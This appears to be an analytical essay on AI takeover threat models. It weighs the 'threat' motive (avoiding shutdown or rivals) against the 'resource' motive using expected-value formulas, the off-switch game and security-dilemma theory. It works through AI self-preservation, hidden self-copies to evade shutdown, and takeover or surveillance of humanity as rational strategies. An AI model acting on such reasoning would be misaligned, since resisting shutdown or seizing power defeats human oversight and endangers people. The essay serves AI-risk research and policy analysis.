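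As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the theorem is also about the space of possible goals, not any particular AI. The paper treats it as an open question whether today's trained systems represent shutdown as a loss at all, and adds that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly address this gap. They argue formally that an agent that learns one of the many goals consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

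### Whether avoiding shutdown leads to disempowerment

An AI might resist shutdown without wanting to disempower humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad bases his criticism on this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He starts by distinguishing between finding power useful and pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that many AIs would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

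He argues that the results of Turner and colleagues support a different premise from the one the argument needs. Their results are about avoiding shutdown. In the usual argument for AI catastrophe, the claim that an AI would avoid shutdown is a reply to people who say that we could simply turn off an AI that was trying to disempower us. It does not explain why the AI would be trying to do so.

Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap and rejects both. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open would take as many resources as possible. He replies, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humans might close off options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. And even an agent that values its options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorem already shows that agents seek power. But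 power in Turner's sense only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that position for a benign goal such as saving the whales.

He concedes that the argument would succeed if AIs saw the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the threat motive. Omohundro's chess-playing robot starts with no wish to disempower people, but it resists shutdown, and its wish to avoid shutdown would explain any later wish to disempower them. Thorstad is still right that the argument is incomplete, because the robot only has to deal with the people who can reach its switch.

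"Necessary" is too strong a condition, however. Disempowering humanity only has to be better, by the AI's own standard, than every other way of staying on. Saklakov's formulas leave out these alternatives, but one is easy to add. Suppose the AI in the main example could spend 5*r* on a hidden copy of itself, which would cut its shutdown risk from 1% to 0.1% per step. Its expected value would then be 91*r* − 5*r*, or 86*r*. Takeover would be better than making the copy only if it cost less than 13*r*, compared with 48.75*r* if the only alternative were doing nothing.

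Such precautions might lead to more drastic ones. An engineer who found the hidden copy would conclude that the AI could not be trusted, and would try to shut down every copy, perhaps with help from the police or the army. The AI would then be in more danger and have more people to deal with. If each precaution provoked a stronger reaction, the AI might be safe only when nobody was left who could interfere. But an AI that foresaw this would have a reason not to take the first precaution unless it expected to win. The threat of shutdown therefore gives an AI a reason to disempower everyone mainly if it could defeat humanity but could not hide from it.

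Thorstad's other objections concern the counting of states. In his "Dreamland" example, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, it offers more futures than either room, so by the same theorem most shuffles favour going there. If we accept this result, we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if we think a sophisticated AI would treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, we can infer little about what it would do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too.

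He also denies that we can learn what an actual agent is like by shuffling its goals. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding the many other crimes he could commit against her to the list of options makes harmful shuffles far more numerous, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. Similarly, an AI's goals come from its training, not from a random draw.

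These objections show that we can't derive a probability from the theorem. They do less to weaken the threat motive itself, which doesn't rely on counting. An AI that wants to prove theorems would prove none in Dreamland or while it was off, so it has a reason to avoid both. The risk from real AIs depends on whether they will have lasting goals of this kind, and whether they will care enough about human control to accept shutdown anyway.

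Thorstad thinks an AI would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that language models grasp such moral points, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objects that the theorems treat AIs as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to respond to reasons against doing so.

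The same paper distinguishes understanding that an act is wrong from being motivated to avoid it, and GPT-4o's answer is evidence only of understanding. Experiments that give an AI a real opportunity to prevent its own shutdown are a better test of motivation. But Thorstad is right that anyone who expects this motivation to fail has to give an argument, and neither Turner's theorem nor Saklakov's model provides one.

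### Rivals, successors and the deadline they set

The threat from rival systems comes closer than the threat of shutdown to meeting Thorstad's condition. Only a few people can switch a given AI off, but anyone with enough hardware and knowledge could build a rival, and people who lack them today may have them in ten years. An AI that wanted to rule out rivals permanently would have to consider what the whole of humanity might do. Rivals therefore give an AI a stronger reason than shutdown does to disempower everyone, but the formal models cover shutdown, and the argument about rivals remains informal.

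In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares warns that humans could build a second superintelligence. He argues that it would probably be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to build all of its infrastructure to withstand whatever they produced next. In a footnote, he considers surveillance as an alternative. The AI would have to detect and stop every attempt to build a competitor while the people involved did their best to defeat the monitoring, and he asks why it would leave such "clever antagonists" at its rear.

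According to *Instrumental Convergence*, a supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI has to stop rivals by a deadline it does not control, because humans may finish another superintelligence at any moment. This could force a young AI to act prematurely. To end the danger for good, it would have to remove humanity's ability to build competitors or gain so great an advantage that no later superintelligence could inconvenience it even slightly. The supplement adds that such an advantage may be impossible if some attacks always take substantial resources to defend against.

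What an AI knows about a deadline affects whether it acts early. Suppose it were certain that a rival would appear in exactly 100 steps and that nothing would threaten it before then. If takeover took one step and caused the same loss whenever it happened, the AI would do best to wait until the last safe moment, because it would collect its reward in the meantime and delay the loss. It would have more reason to wait if it were growing stronger. An AI has reason to act early if it is uncertain about the date or if takeover needs long preparation. Secrecy about a competing project might therefore make an AI more likely to strike early than an announced launch date would, provided the AI suspected that the project existed.

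The AI's own developer is often the most likely to build a rival. AI companies regularly replace their models with newer ones, and *If Anyone Builds It* includes the developer's own work among the projects that an AI would want to stop. Replacement can pose two threats to the old model, since the company may turn it off and also give its hardware, users and influence to a system with different goals. A promise to keep the old model running, perhaps on a single server, would address only the shutdown, because its successor would still be the one shaping the future.

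A successor with the same goals would be no threat. If it were more capable, the old model would have a reason to welcome it, even if that meant being shut down. An AI that helps to train its successor might therefore try to pass its goals on, which would protect them without taking anything from the rest of humanity, but it would need a reliable way to do so. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that an AI will want better versions of itself only to the extent that it can make them share its preferences. Human developers face the same problem with AI. An AI that could not solve it would have a reason to prevent all successors, including any it could build itself.

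### Guarding humans instead of removing them

Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI risk, disputes Soares's claim that surveillance is the harder option. In a reply beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that an AI society could maintain several superintelligent police for every human with less than one trillionth of its resources. Their upkeep would not be large compared with the energy the humans' own bodies use. The police would need no special technology, because they would be more copies of the secure AI and robotic systems the society already used everywhere else.

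A rough calculation supports him for an advanced AI but not for a new one. If every person had ten guards, each running on 100 watts (about as much power as a human body uses), guarding eight billion people would take 8 trillion watts. On Ord's figures, this is less than one part in 30 trillion of the Sun's output, but two thirds of all the power that humanity now commands. An AI that had enclosed the Sun could easily spare that much power, but one that had just escaped from a data centre would not have it.

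Soares and Shulman are partly describing different moments. Soares describes the period just after humanity builds its first superintelligence, when the AI may have few robots and someone else may be close to finishing a second one. Shulman describes a society in which secure machines are everywhere. The danger to human life from this motive is greatest between these two moments, when the AI can kill people but can't yet monitor them. Humans would be safer if this interval were short, or if the AI had an easier way to prevent a rival in the meantime than killing people.

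If a superintelligence requires large data centres and advanced chips, an AI might be able to prevent rivals by seizing or disabling that hardware and otherwise leaving people alone. This would take far less effort than monitoring eight billion people. It would stop being enough if humans found methods that worked on ordinary computers, and the AI might not want to rely on a guess about how soon that would happen.

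Shulman's reply also concerns killing, and it is much less reassuring about power. An AI acting on the threat motive could use universal policing to disempower humanity without killing it. If machines watched people at all times and stopped them from building anything that could challenge the machines, people might still live long and comfortable lives, but they could not change the arrangement or decide much about the world beyond their homes.

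An AI with slight concern for humans would probably keep them alive under guard. Suppose a rival would take half of everything the AI could gain, and the AI values human self-government at one billionth of that total. It would leave humans unguarded only if it thought the chance of their ever building such a rival was below two in a billion. Humans would already have built one superintelligence, so they could hardly persuade it that the chance was so small. Keeping them alive under guard would take much less than a billionth of the AI's resources, so its concern would be enough for it to spare their lives, though far too weak for it to leave them free.

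## Weighing both motives in one calculation

An AI that has a reason to disempower humans may still do better by leaving them in charge. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how the AI's prospects from cooperating compare with those from successful and failed aggression. Omohundro's drives look most threatening in a machine that is sure to win, since one that might lose has less reason to attack and could fail if it did.

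Reducing an AI's chance of a successful takeover also weakens its motivation to attempt one, and the weaker motivation can lower the danger more than the reduced chance does. If the AI would attempt a takeover whatever its odds, cutting its chance of success from 90% to 50% would nearly halve the danger. If it would attempt one only at odds above 60%, the same cut would remove the danger.

In Shulman's comparison, the resource motive makes successful aggression more valuable, and the threat motive makes cooperation less valuable because humans might end the cooperation by switching the AI off.

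### When an attempt is rational

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller list of conditions for an AI to seek power in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). The AI must make plans, act on them and stick to them, and the plans it considers must include ones for seizing power. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet these conditions or something close to them, because an AI must meet most of them to run a company.

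He is less sure that such an AI would have sufficient incentive to seize power. He compares the AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best plan for gaining power in ways nobody intended, with its best option that is not rogue. The choice depends on the odds of success and on four attitudes:

- *Satisfaction* is how good the AI finds the best non-rogue option.
- *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would have after succeeding.
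- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or stealing.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money on those terms, how she feels about theft, and how bad it would be to get caught.

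Now suppose she learns that the company plans to dismiss her next week. She becomes less satisfied with staying honest. She also becomes less averse to failure, because the job she would lose if caught is one she is about to lose anyway. A threat can therefore make a gamble attractive even to someone who wants nothing more than she already has.

According to Carlsmith, much of the classic literature on AI risk avoids these complications by assuming an AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI need not worry about failure and can probably find a route that its inhibitions allow, so a slight preference for being in charge is enough to motivate a takeover. When takeover is difficult, Carlsmith argues, showing that power would be useful to the AI is not enough, because the details of its options and motives also matter.

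A reader commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier presentation of these ideas, doubts that the comparison would favour cooperation in the case that matters most, when an AI is capable enough to help build a safe superintelligence. To favour cooperation, the AI would have to expect to gain more from fair credit for its help than from a takeover. People could give fair credit only if they could check the AI's work, and the reader is not optimistic about any existing proposal for checking it.

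### One formula for both motives

Saklakov's shutdown model covers only the threat motive and assumes that takeover always succeeds. Two additions, which are not in Saklakov's paper, bring in the resource motive and the possibility of failure. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

As before, *r* is the AI's reward per step, γ is its discount factor, *p* is the shutdown risk per step and *C* is the one-off cost of attempting a takeover. Let *s* be the chance that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the AI gets nothing further. If it succeeds, the AI's reward rises by a fraction *k*, from *r* to (1 + *k*)*r* per step. Takeover pays if

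*s*(1 + *k*)γ*r* ÷ (1 − γ) − *C* > *r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

The left side is the value of attempting a takeover, and the right side is the value of staying under human control. The resource motive enters through *k* and the threat motive through *p*.

In the formula, *k* compares what an AI would get by being in charge with what it would get by working under human control, where it might have the use of a single data centre. That difference is much larger than the gain Christiano and Greenblatt estimate, which is how much more an AI already in charge would get by ignoring human survival.

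Let γ be 0.99 and *C* be 10*r*. If the AI has only the threat motive, with *k* at zero and a 1% shutdown risk, staying is worth 50.25*r* and attempting takeover is worth 99*sr* − 10*r*. The attempt is therefore worth more than staying when *s* exceeds about 0.61.

If the AI has only the resource motive, *p* is zero and staying is worth 100*r*. With a 90% chance of success, takeover is worth more than staying only if the AI expects to be more than about 23% better off (*k* > 0.23). With a 50% chance, it would have to expect more than twice its present reward.

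Neither motive may be enough alone. Suppose the AI has an even chance of success and would gain half as much reward again:

| Motives | Value of staying | Value of attempting takeover | Does takeover pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (*k* = 0, *p* = 0) | 100*r* | 39.5*r* | No |
| Resource only (*k* = 0.5, *p* = 0) | 100*r* | 64.25*r* | No |
| Threat only (*k* = 0, *p* = 0.01) | 50.25*r* | 39.5*r* | No |
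| Both (*k* = 0.5, *p* = 0.01) | 50.25*r* | 64.25*r* | Yes |

An AI with neither motive would lose 60.5*r* by trying to disempower humans. The prospect of more resources adds 24.75*r* to the value of the attempt, and escaping the risk of shutdown adds 49.75*r*. Neither is enough to offset the loss alone, but together they add 74.5*r*, which exceeds it.

In this case, removing either motive would prevent the takeover, even though the threat motive is worth twice as much as the resource motive in the table. Knowing which motive mainly drives an AI is therefore a poor guide to what would stop it. If the AI had better odds, with *s* at 0.9 and everything else unchanged, either motive would be sufficient alone, so humans would have to deal with both.

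Escaping shutdown can never be worth more to the AI than the future it would lose by being shut down, which is 100*r* in these examples. The resource motive has no such limit. If *k* were a billion, takeover would be worth attempting even with a chance of success of about one in a billion.

Inhibitions belong in *C*, together with practical losses such as hardware destroyed in the fighting, and they count equally against both motives. In the last row of the table, takeover is better than staying by 14*r*, so an aversion to lying or violence greater than 14*r* would prevent it. However, Carlsmith points out that an inhibition applies to what the AI has to do to gain power, and that an AI with many routes to power may find one it doesn't mind taking.

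### Goals that limited resources satisfy

Shulman suggests that if developers can't make AIs reliably safe, they might still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands humans could meet with few resources. If an AI already gets 98% of the highest reward it could ever have, its *k* is at most about 0.02. If humans never threatened to shut it down, takeover would not be worthwhile even if success were certain, because the attempt would be worth 91*r*, while not attempting it would be worth 100*r*.

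A satiable goal does little to reduce the threat motive, because an AI that wants a modest supply of electricity forever would lose all of it if someone switched it off. With a 1% shutdown risk, the same AI would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above about 0.60, almost the same threshold as before. To make such an AI peaceful, humans would have to satisfy it and also give it some assurance that the supply will continue, which raises the question of whether it could trust their promises.

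An AI that finishes its task has less to protect afterwards, but it might still worry that its work is not secure. Suppose an AI wants one statue to exist and is 99.9% sure that the statue will survive. Taking over the world to guard it could add at most 0.1 percentage points to that chance, so an attempt with even a 1% risk of getting the statue destroyed would do more harm than good. A takeover could be justified on these grounds only if it carried almost no risk.

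The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives a reason to doubt that satiable goals are realistic. It predicts that a superintelligence will care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". If even one of these preferences is open-ended, the AI could devote more resources to it by not sharing the universe with humans, so it would still have a resource motive after satisfying all the others.

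The strength of this objection depends on how quickly the open-ended preference runs into diminishing returns. Suppose 99% of an AI's reward comes from wishes that are already satisfied and 1% comes from a wish for more computers. If the reward from that wish grows in proportion to the number of computers, a thousandfold increase raises the AI's total reward about elevenfold, and takeover is worth attempting with about a one-in-ten chance of success. But if every tenfold increase adds 1% of the present reward, a thousandfold increase adds only 3%, and takeover isn't worth attempting at any odds. Both preferences are open-ended, since more is always better, but only the proportional one defeats Shulman's proposal in this example. Developers would have to rule out strong preferences of that kind, including any that arose in training without their knowledge.

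### Indifference to shutdown

A more direct way to weaken the threat motive is to make an AI indifferent to shutdown. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to modify an agent's goal so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues write that this approach at best makes the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The agent then has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

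In the formula, an AI that regards shutdown as no loss values staying at 100*r* whatever the shutdown risk. It still wants resources, so it would attempt a takeover if *k* were large enough. Other threats also remain. If half of the 1% risk came from a rival system that would displace the AI, staying would be worth about 67*r*. An AI that wanted no extra resources would then attempt a takeover if its odds of success were above about 0.78, compared with 0.61 if it also feared shutdown.

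That figure assumes that a failed takeover is still worth nothing to the AI. This may no longer be true if the AI doesn't mind being off, because humans would probably respond to a failed attempt by switching it off. Consider an AI that faces no shutdown risk while it cooperates and would gain 50% more reward by taking over. Ordinarily it would need a 74% chance of success. If it considers shutdown after a failed attempt as good as staying on, it needs only about 21%.

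Indifference to shutdown can make an AI with a resource motive more dangerous. Such an AI has no reason to take over to avoid being shut down, but the prospect of shutdown after a failed takeover does not deter it either. To avoid this, developers would have to make the AI indifferent to ordinary shutdown but not to the consequences of a failed takeover, or rely on strong inhibitions. The problem would be smaller for an AI whose goal takes few resources to satisfy, since it would have little to gain from a takeover.

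### Impatience and risk aversion

In the shutdown model, impatience quickly weakens the threat motive. With γ at 0.9, an AI would tolerate a 1% shutdown risk even if takeover were free and certain to succeed. But Saklakov calculates that at a 10% risk per step, the same AI would give up as much as 3.74*r* for a takeover that was certain to succeed.

Impatience weakens the resource motive less if the gain is large and arrives soon. If an AI with γ at 0.9 faces no shutdown risk, has a 90% chance of success and gives up 10*r* to make the attempt, takeover is worthwhile once *k* exceeds about 1.5, compared with 0.23 for the more patient AI. An impatient AI might therefore ignore a distant risk of shutdown and still steal computing power that it could use at once.

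However, many resources take time to put to use. Land, for example, is worth little to an AI until it has built something there. If the extra reward began 50 steps later than the formula assumes, *k* would have to exceed about 0.39 for the patient AI and about 285 for the impatient one.

It is unclear how patient future AIs will be. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about the future with no time limit, and notes that many useful tasks are short. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. But other useful tasks, such as managing a retirement portfolio, take years. An AI could also develop a longer time horizon than its developers intended, for example if training gave it an idea of harmlessness that includes preventing harm in the distant future.

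Risk aversion, a reluctance to gamble even when the gamble is favourable on average, weakens both motives. Suppose the cost of takeover is zero, γ stays at 0.99, and the AI values any total reward by its square root, so that four times the reward is only twice as good. An AI with only the threat motive and a 1% shutdown risk would then need a 67% chance of success, up from 51% without risk aversion. An AI with only the resource motive that expected to double its reward would need 71%, also up from 51%.

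Caution weakens the resource motive slightly more than the threat motive, because an AI seeking resources would be giving up something certain if it tried to disempower humans. An AI that fears shutdown has no safe choice, since it may lose everything soon even if it cooperates. People who hope caution will keep an AI peaceful therefore have to make cooperation safe for it as well as rewarding.

### Uncertainty about the objective

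The calculations so far treat shutdown as a random accident. But people usually switch a machine off for a reason, and an AI that wanted to serve them could learn from their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this possibility in their off-switch game.

The game has a human and a robot. The robot wants to do what is best for the human, but it is not sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, could be positive or negative, and it can do one of three things:

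- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields zero.
- It can switch itself off, which also yields zero.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows the true value will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 7, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

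Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more certain of the action's value. If it is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake.

The robot has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. In the example above, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the action's true value. Waiting is then worth 7 − 10*e*, so the robot bypasses the human if *e* is greater than 30%. If the robot had been 95% sure that the action was good, it would have bypassed the human at any error rate above 5%. In this example, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues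 illustrate the problem with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

Developers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence supports is less useful, and in the paper's simulations it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. The model assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch and learn what it needed from them before deciding whether to act.

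Under these assumptions, this kind of uncertainty weakens both motives. The robot does not regard a sensible shutdown as a loss, because it would not want to do something that harms the human. It also has a reason not to take resources the human refuses to give it, because the refusal is evidence that taking them would do harm. It might still resist a thief who tried to switch it off, since the thief's decision is not evidence of what the robot's owner wants.

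All of this assumes that the robot's goal is the human's good. Uncertainty alone would not be enough. An AI that was unsure whether it wanted stamps or coins, but sure that it did not care about people, would learn nothing about its goal from a person reaching for the switch. It would have both motives at full strength, because more resources and more time would help it achieve either goal. The off-switch game therefore describes a way to build an aligned AI, but offers little protection against a misaligned one.

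### Other options and human reactions

The formula compares an immediate takeover with permanent cooperation, but a real AI would have many options in between. In the case where both motives together made takeover worthwhile, the AI might also be able to make the hidden copy of itself considered earlier. That option would be worth 86*r*, more than the 64.25*r* it could expect from a takeover. To prefer takeover, the AI would have to expect almost twice its present reward. The copy removes most of the threat motive, so the decision depends mainly on how much the AI values additional resources.

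An AI might also get more resources without seizing power. If it could raise its reward by 30% through lawful work, with the shutdown risk still at 1%, staying would be worth 65.3*r* and takeover would no longer be the better choice. The hidden copy also raises the value of what the AI can get without a takeover, but it leaves humans less secure, while lawful work leaves them better informed. An AI could also wait. Saklakov shows that it should take over immediately or never if nothing changes over time, but this need not hold if waiting would improve its odds or reduce its losses from a takeover.

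The formula also keeps Saklakov's fixed *p*, but Saklakov's two-player game lets humans respond. Humans choose to trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI chooses to cooperate or fight. If fighting would leave the AI worse off, trust and cooperation can be stable. If the AI would gain by fighting, humans who know this will try to shut it down first, and no peaceful outcome is stable. Saklakov assumes each side knows the other's incentives, which is unrealistic because humans would have to estimate what the AI wants and how likely it thinks it is to win.

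Overestimating the threat from an AI could give it a reason to attack. Consider an AI that wants no extra resources, has an even chance of winning if it attacks, and faces a 1% shutdown risk. It prefers to cooperate, because cooperating is worth 50.25*r* and attacking is worth 39.5*r*. If people wrongly suspected it of planning an attack and raised the shutdown risk to 1.6%, cooperating would be worth only 38.7*r*, and the AI would do better by attacking.

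## How human defences change each motive

A defence can make an AI more or less likely to attack, depending on which part of the AI's calculation the defence changes. If humans become more prepared to switch an AI off, they can provoke the attack they fear. A better lock on a power station doesn't do this, because it makes the station harder to take without threatening an AI that leaves the station alone.

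### Three kinds of defence

Some defences protect the assets humans hold. Securing infrastructure makes it harder to seize, and spreading assets over many places limits what the AI gains from any one success. In the combined formula, these defences lower the AI's chance of success *s* and raise the cost of an attempt *C*. They may also lower *k*, the extra reward the AI expects from winning.

Other defences let humans shut the AI down or retaliate against something it values. They make a takeover less likely to succeed, but humans could also use them against an AI that has done nothing wrong.

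A third kind of defence limits rival AI systems, for example through rules on who may build an AI powerful enough to compete with existing ones. Governments might adopt such rules purely for human safety, but the rules would also remove one danger to existing AIs.

| Defence | Effect on the resource motive | Effect on the threat motive |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting what humans hold | Lowers the return, because taking is harder and may yield less | Lowers the return, because disarming humans is harder |
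| Shutdown or retaliation only after misconduct | Lowers the return, because an attempt is more likely to end badly | Lowers the return, and a compliant AI has nothing more to fear |
| Shutdown that may come regardless of conduct | Makes success less likely, but leaves the AI with less to lose | Makes success less likely, but strengthens the motive |
| Limits on rival systems | Little effect | Weakens the motive, because fewer competitors can appear |

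Protection works against both motives. Suppose it raises *C* from 10*r* to 30*r*, with γ still at 0.99. An AI that wants no extra resources and faces a 1% shutdown risk would need an 81% chance of success, up from 61%. An AI that faces no shutdown risk but would gain 50% more reward would need 88%, up from 74%.

Humans can also make their holdings less valuable to a conqueror. If seizing the economy would wreck it, and the AI expected only 10% more reward from winning instead of 50%, a takeover with the same losses from conflict would not be worthwhile even if success were certain. This defence weakens only the resource motive, and history suggests it may not be reliable. The political scientist Robert Jervis notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War, but this trade did not prevent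 war between them.

Limits on rival AIs mainly affect the threat motive. They would have to apply to the AI's own developer to weaken that motive much, because the developer's next model may be the most likely rival. But a developer that stopped building successors would give up the usual way of replacing a flawed model.

### Why shutdown both deters and provokes

At a shutdown risk of 1% per step, the AI with only the threat motive (*k* = 0, *C* = 10*r*) attempts a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds about 0.61. If humans raise the risk to 5%, the value of staying under human control falls to 16.8*r*, and the AI attempts a takeover at any chance of success above about 0.27.

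The stronger defence can still work if it reduces the AI's chance of success below the new threshold. Suppose the AI cooperated before the change because its chance was 50%, below the old threshold. If the new defences cut its chance to 20%, it still cooperates. If they cut it only to 35%, which is above the new threshold, it attacks. Humans would have made a takeover harder, but they would now face an attempt with a 35% chance of success where before they faced none.

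States have fought at poor odds for similar reasons. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis argues that states are much more likely to go to war because they fear the consequences of not fighting than because victory attracts them. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 even though its army thought its chance of winning was only fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces.

Human defences deter an AI only if they lower its own estimate of its chance of success. *Deterrence and Perception* likewise notes that deterrence between states can misfire when the two sides hold different beliefs about the harm threatened or its probability. A secret defence can't discourage an attack, even though it may defeat one. If an AI knew that humans were more ready to switch it off, but not that they had become better at stopping a takeover, it would have more reason to attack and no additional reason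 to hesitate.

### Shutdown for misconduct and shutdown regardless

In the formula, *p* is the risk an AI runs while it cooperates, which is different from humans' power to shut it down. If humans have a reliable off switch and use it only after misconduct, the switch lowers *s* but leaves *p* at zero.

Conditional shutdown, in which humans switch off an AI only if it fails to comply, deters takeover attempts without provoking them. For example, the AI with a 35% chance of success attacked when it faced a 5% risk. If humans keep the same defences but never switch off a compliant AI, continuing to comply is worth 100*r* and attempting a takeover is worth about 25*r*. The AI would have to expect more than three times its present reward before an attempt was worthwhile.

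However, overseers make mistakes, and a false alarm is an unconditional risk for the AI. This AI would tolerate a false shutdown rate of about 3% per step, while an AI that was certain to win would tolerate only about one in 800. The more easily an AI could take over, the more accurate its overseers have to be.

The risk also grows with the number of bodies that can switch an AI off. If there are ten separate bodies, and each has a 0.5% chance per step of switching the AI off for reasons of its own, the combined risk is about 5% per step. Giving more authorities a switch may make misconduct harder to get away with, but it also lets the most nervous authority shut down a compliant AI. Humans could reduce this problem by requiring several bodies to agree before a shutdown, though that might delay an urgently needed shutdown.

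A misaligned AI faces a further threat because its developers would probably retrain it if they discovered that its goals differed from theirs, even if it had followed every instruction. A 5% chance of discovery at each step, for example, would stay at 5% however well the AI behaved. Better methods of inspecting goals could therefore strengthen the threat motive in the systems that developers most want to find.

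Developers could remove this risk by promising to act only on what an AI does, whatever they learn about its goals. But they would then have to keep running a system they knew was misaligned. That might be acceptable for a weak system with limited access, but it would be reckless for one that could win a conflict.

### The security dilemma

Unconditional shutdown creates what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Jervis contrasts bars on a householder's windows, which alarm only burglars, with Britain's navy. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Protection is like the window bars, while a power to shut down any AI at will is more like the navy.

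Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive a betrayal can wait to see what others do, while one that could not may have to act at the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances in Europe because the sea protected it, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs.

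Protection can also weaken the threat motive by making humans less quick to switch an AI off. Suppose humans value an AI's work at 1, lose 99 if they leave it on and it attacks, and get nothing if they switch it off. They should switch it off if they think the chance of an attack is more than 1%. If better protection cut the loss to 9, they could leave it on at any chance up to 10%. With that protection, they would no longer switch off an honest AI that they thought had a 5% chance of attacking.

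However, security that comes from overwhelming strength can frighten others. Jervis thinks a state is in the best position when it would suffer little if others cheated it, but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation broke down. Humans would be in that position if they could survive an AI's betrayal and still needed its work.

Humans could also ease the dilemma by making the AI less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American analysts thought both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since it would then have less reason to fear a surprise attack. Similarly, an AI might fear shutdown less if humans stored a copy they could restart. Jervis warns that the protected side may use such protection as a shield for hostile acts. That danger would be greater if the AI controlled the copy than if humans did.

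### Deterrence and provocation when the motive is hidden

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare two explanations of war. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to an aggressor, which then demands more. In the spiral model, a state threatens an opponent that was only afraid, and the opponent becomes more hostile. In both cases, the state wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. The notes add that where one policy works, the other often makes things worse.

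Jervis gives an example of each error leading to the next. Many people in Britain came to believe that better understanding could have prevented the First World War. They then treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances, although he was an aggressor.

An AI with only the threat motive resembles the frightened state and wants no extra resources. An AI with a resource motive resembles the aggressor and would get 50% more reward by taking over. Attempting a takeover would reduce either AI's reward by 10*r*. The formula shows how each would respond to three policies.

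| Policy | Shutdown risk if the AI complies | Chance that a takeover succeeds | AI that wants nothing more | AI that would gain 50% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 90% | Cooperates | Attacks |
| Strict, regardless of conduct | 5% | 35% | Attacks | Attacks |
| Strict, but only after misconduct | 0 | 35% | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Leniency is safe with the first AI but dangerous with the second. Being strict however the AI behaves provokes the first and doesn't deter the second, though it makes the second less likely to win. Humans choosing between these two policies would do better with the strict one if they thought there was more than about a 39% chance that their AI was the second, ambitious kind.

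In this formula, a policy that provokes the contented AI cannot deter the ambitious one if both have the same odds, losses and patience. The ambitious AI would lose just as much by being shut down and would gain more by winning. So a higher risk of arbitrary shutdown may not restrain an AI suspected of having a resource motive. To restrain it, human defences have to lower its chance of success enough to offset the extra danger they create.

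Being strict with an AI only after it misbehaves works for both resource-driven and threat-driven AIs, so humans would not need to know which kind they had. They would still need to recognise misbehaviour, and the AI would need to believe that behaving well would keep it safe.

An AI's motive would be hard to infer from its behaviour. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis writes that the same hostile acts can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba looks defensive if he wanted to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union, and offensive if he wanted to put pressure on West Berlin. It looks defensive again if he wanted that pressure to shore up East Germany. An AI that gathers computing power to protect itself raises the same difficulty.

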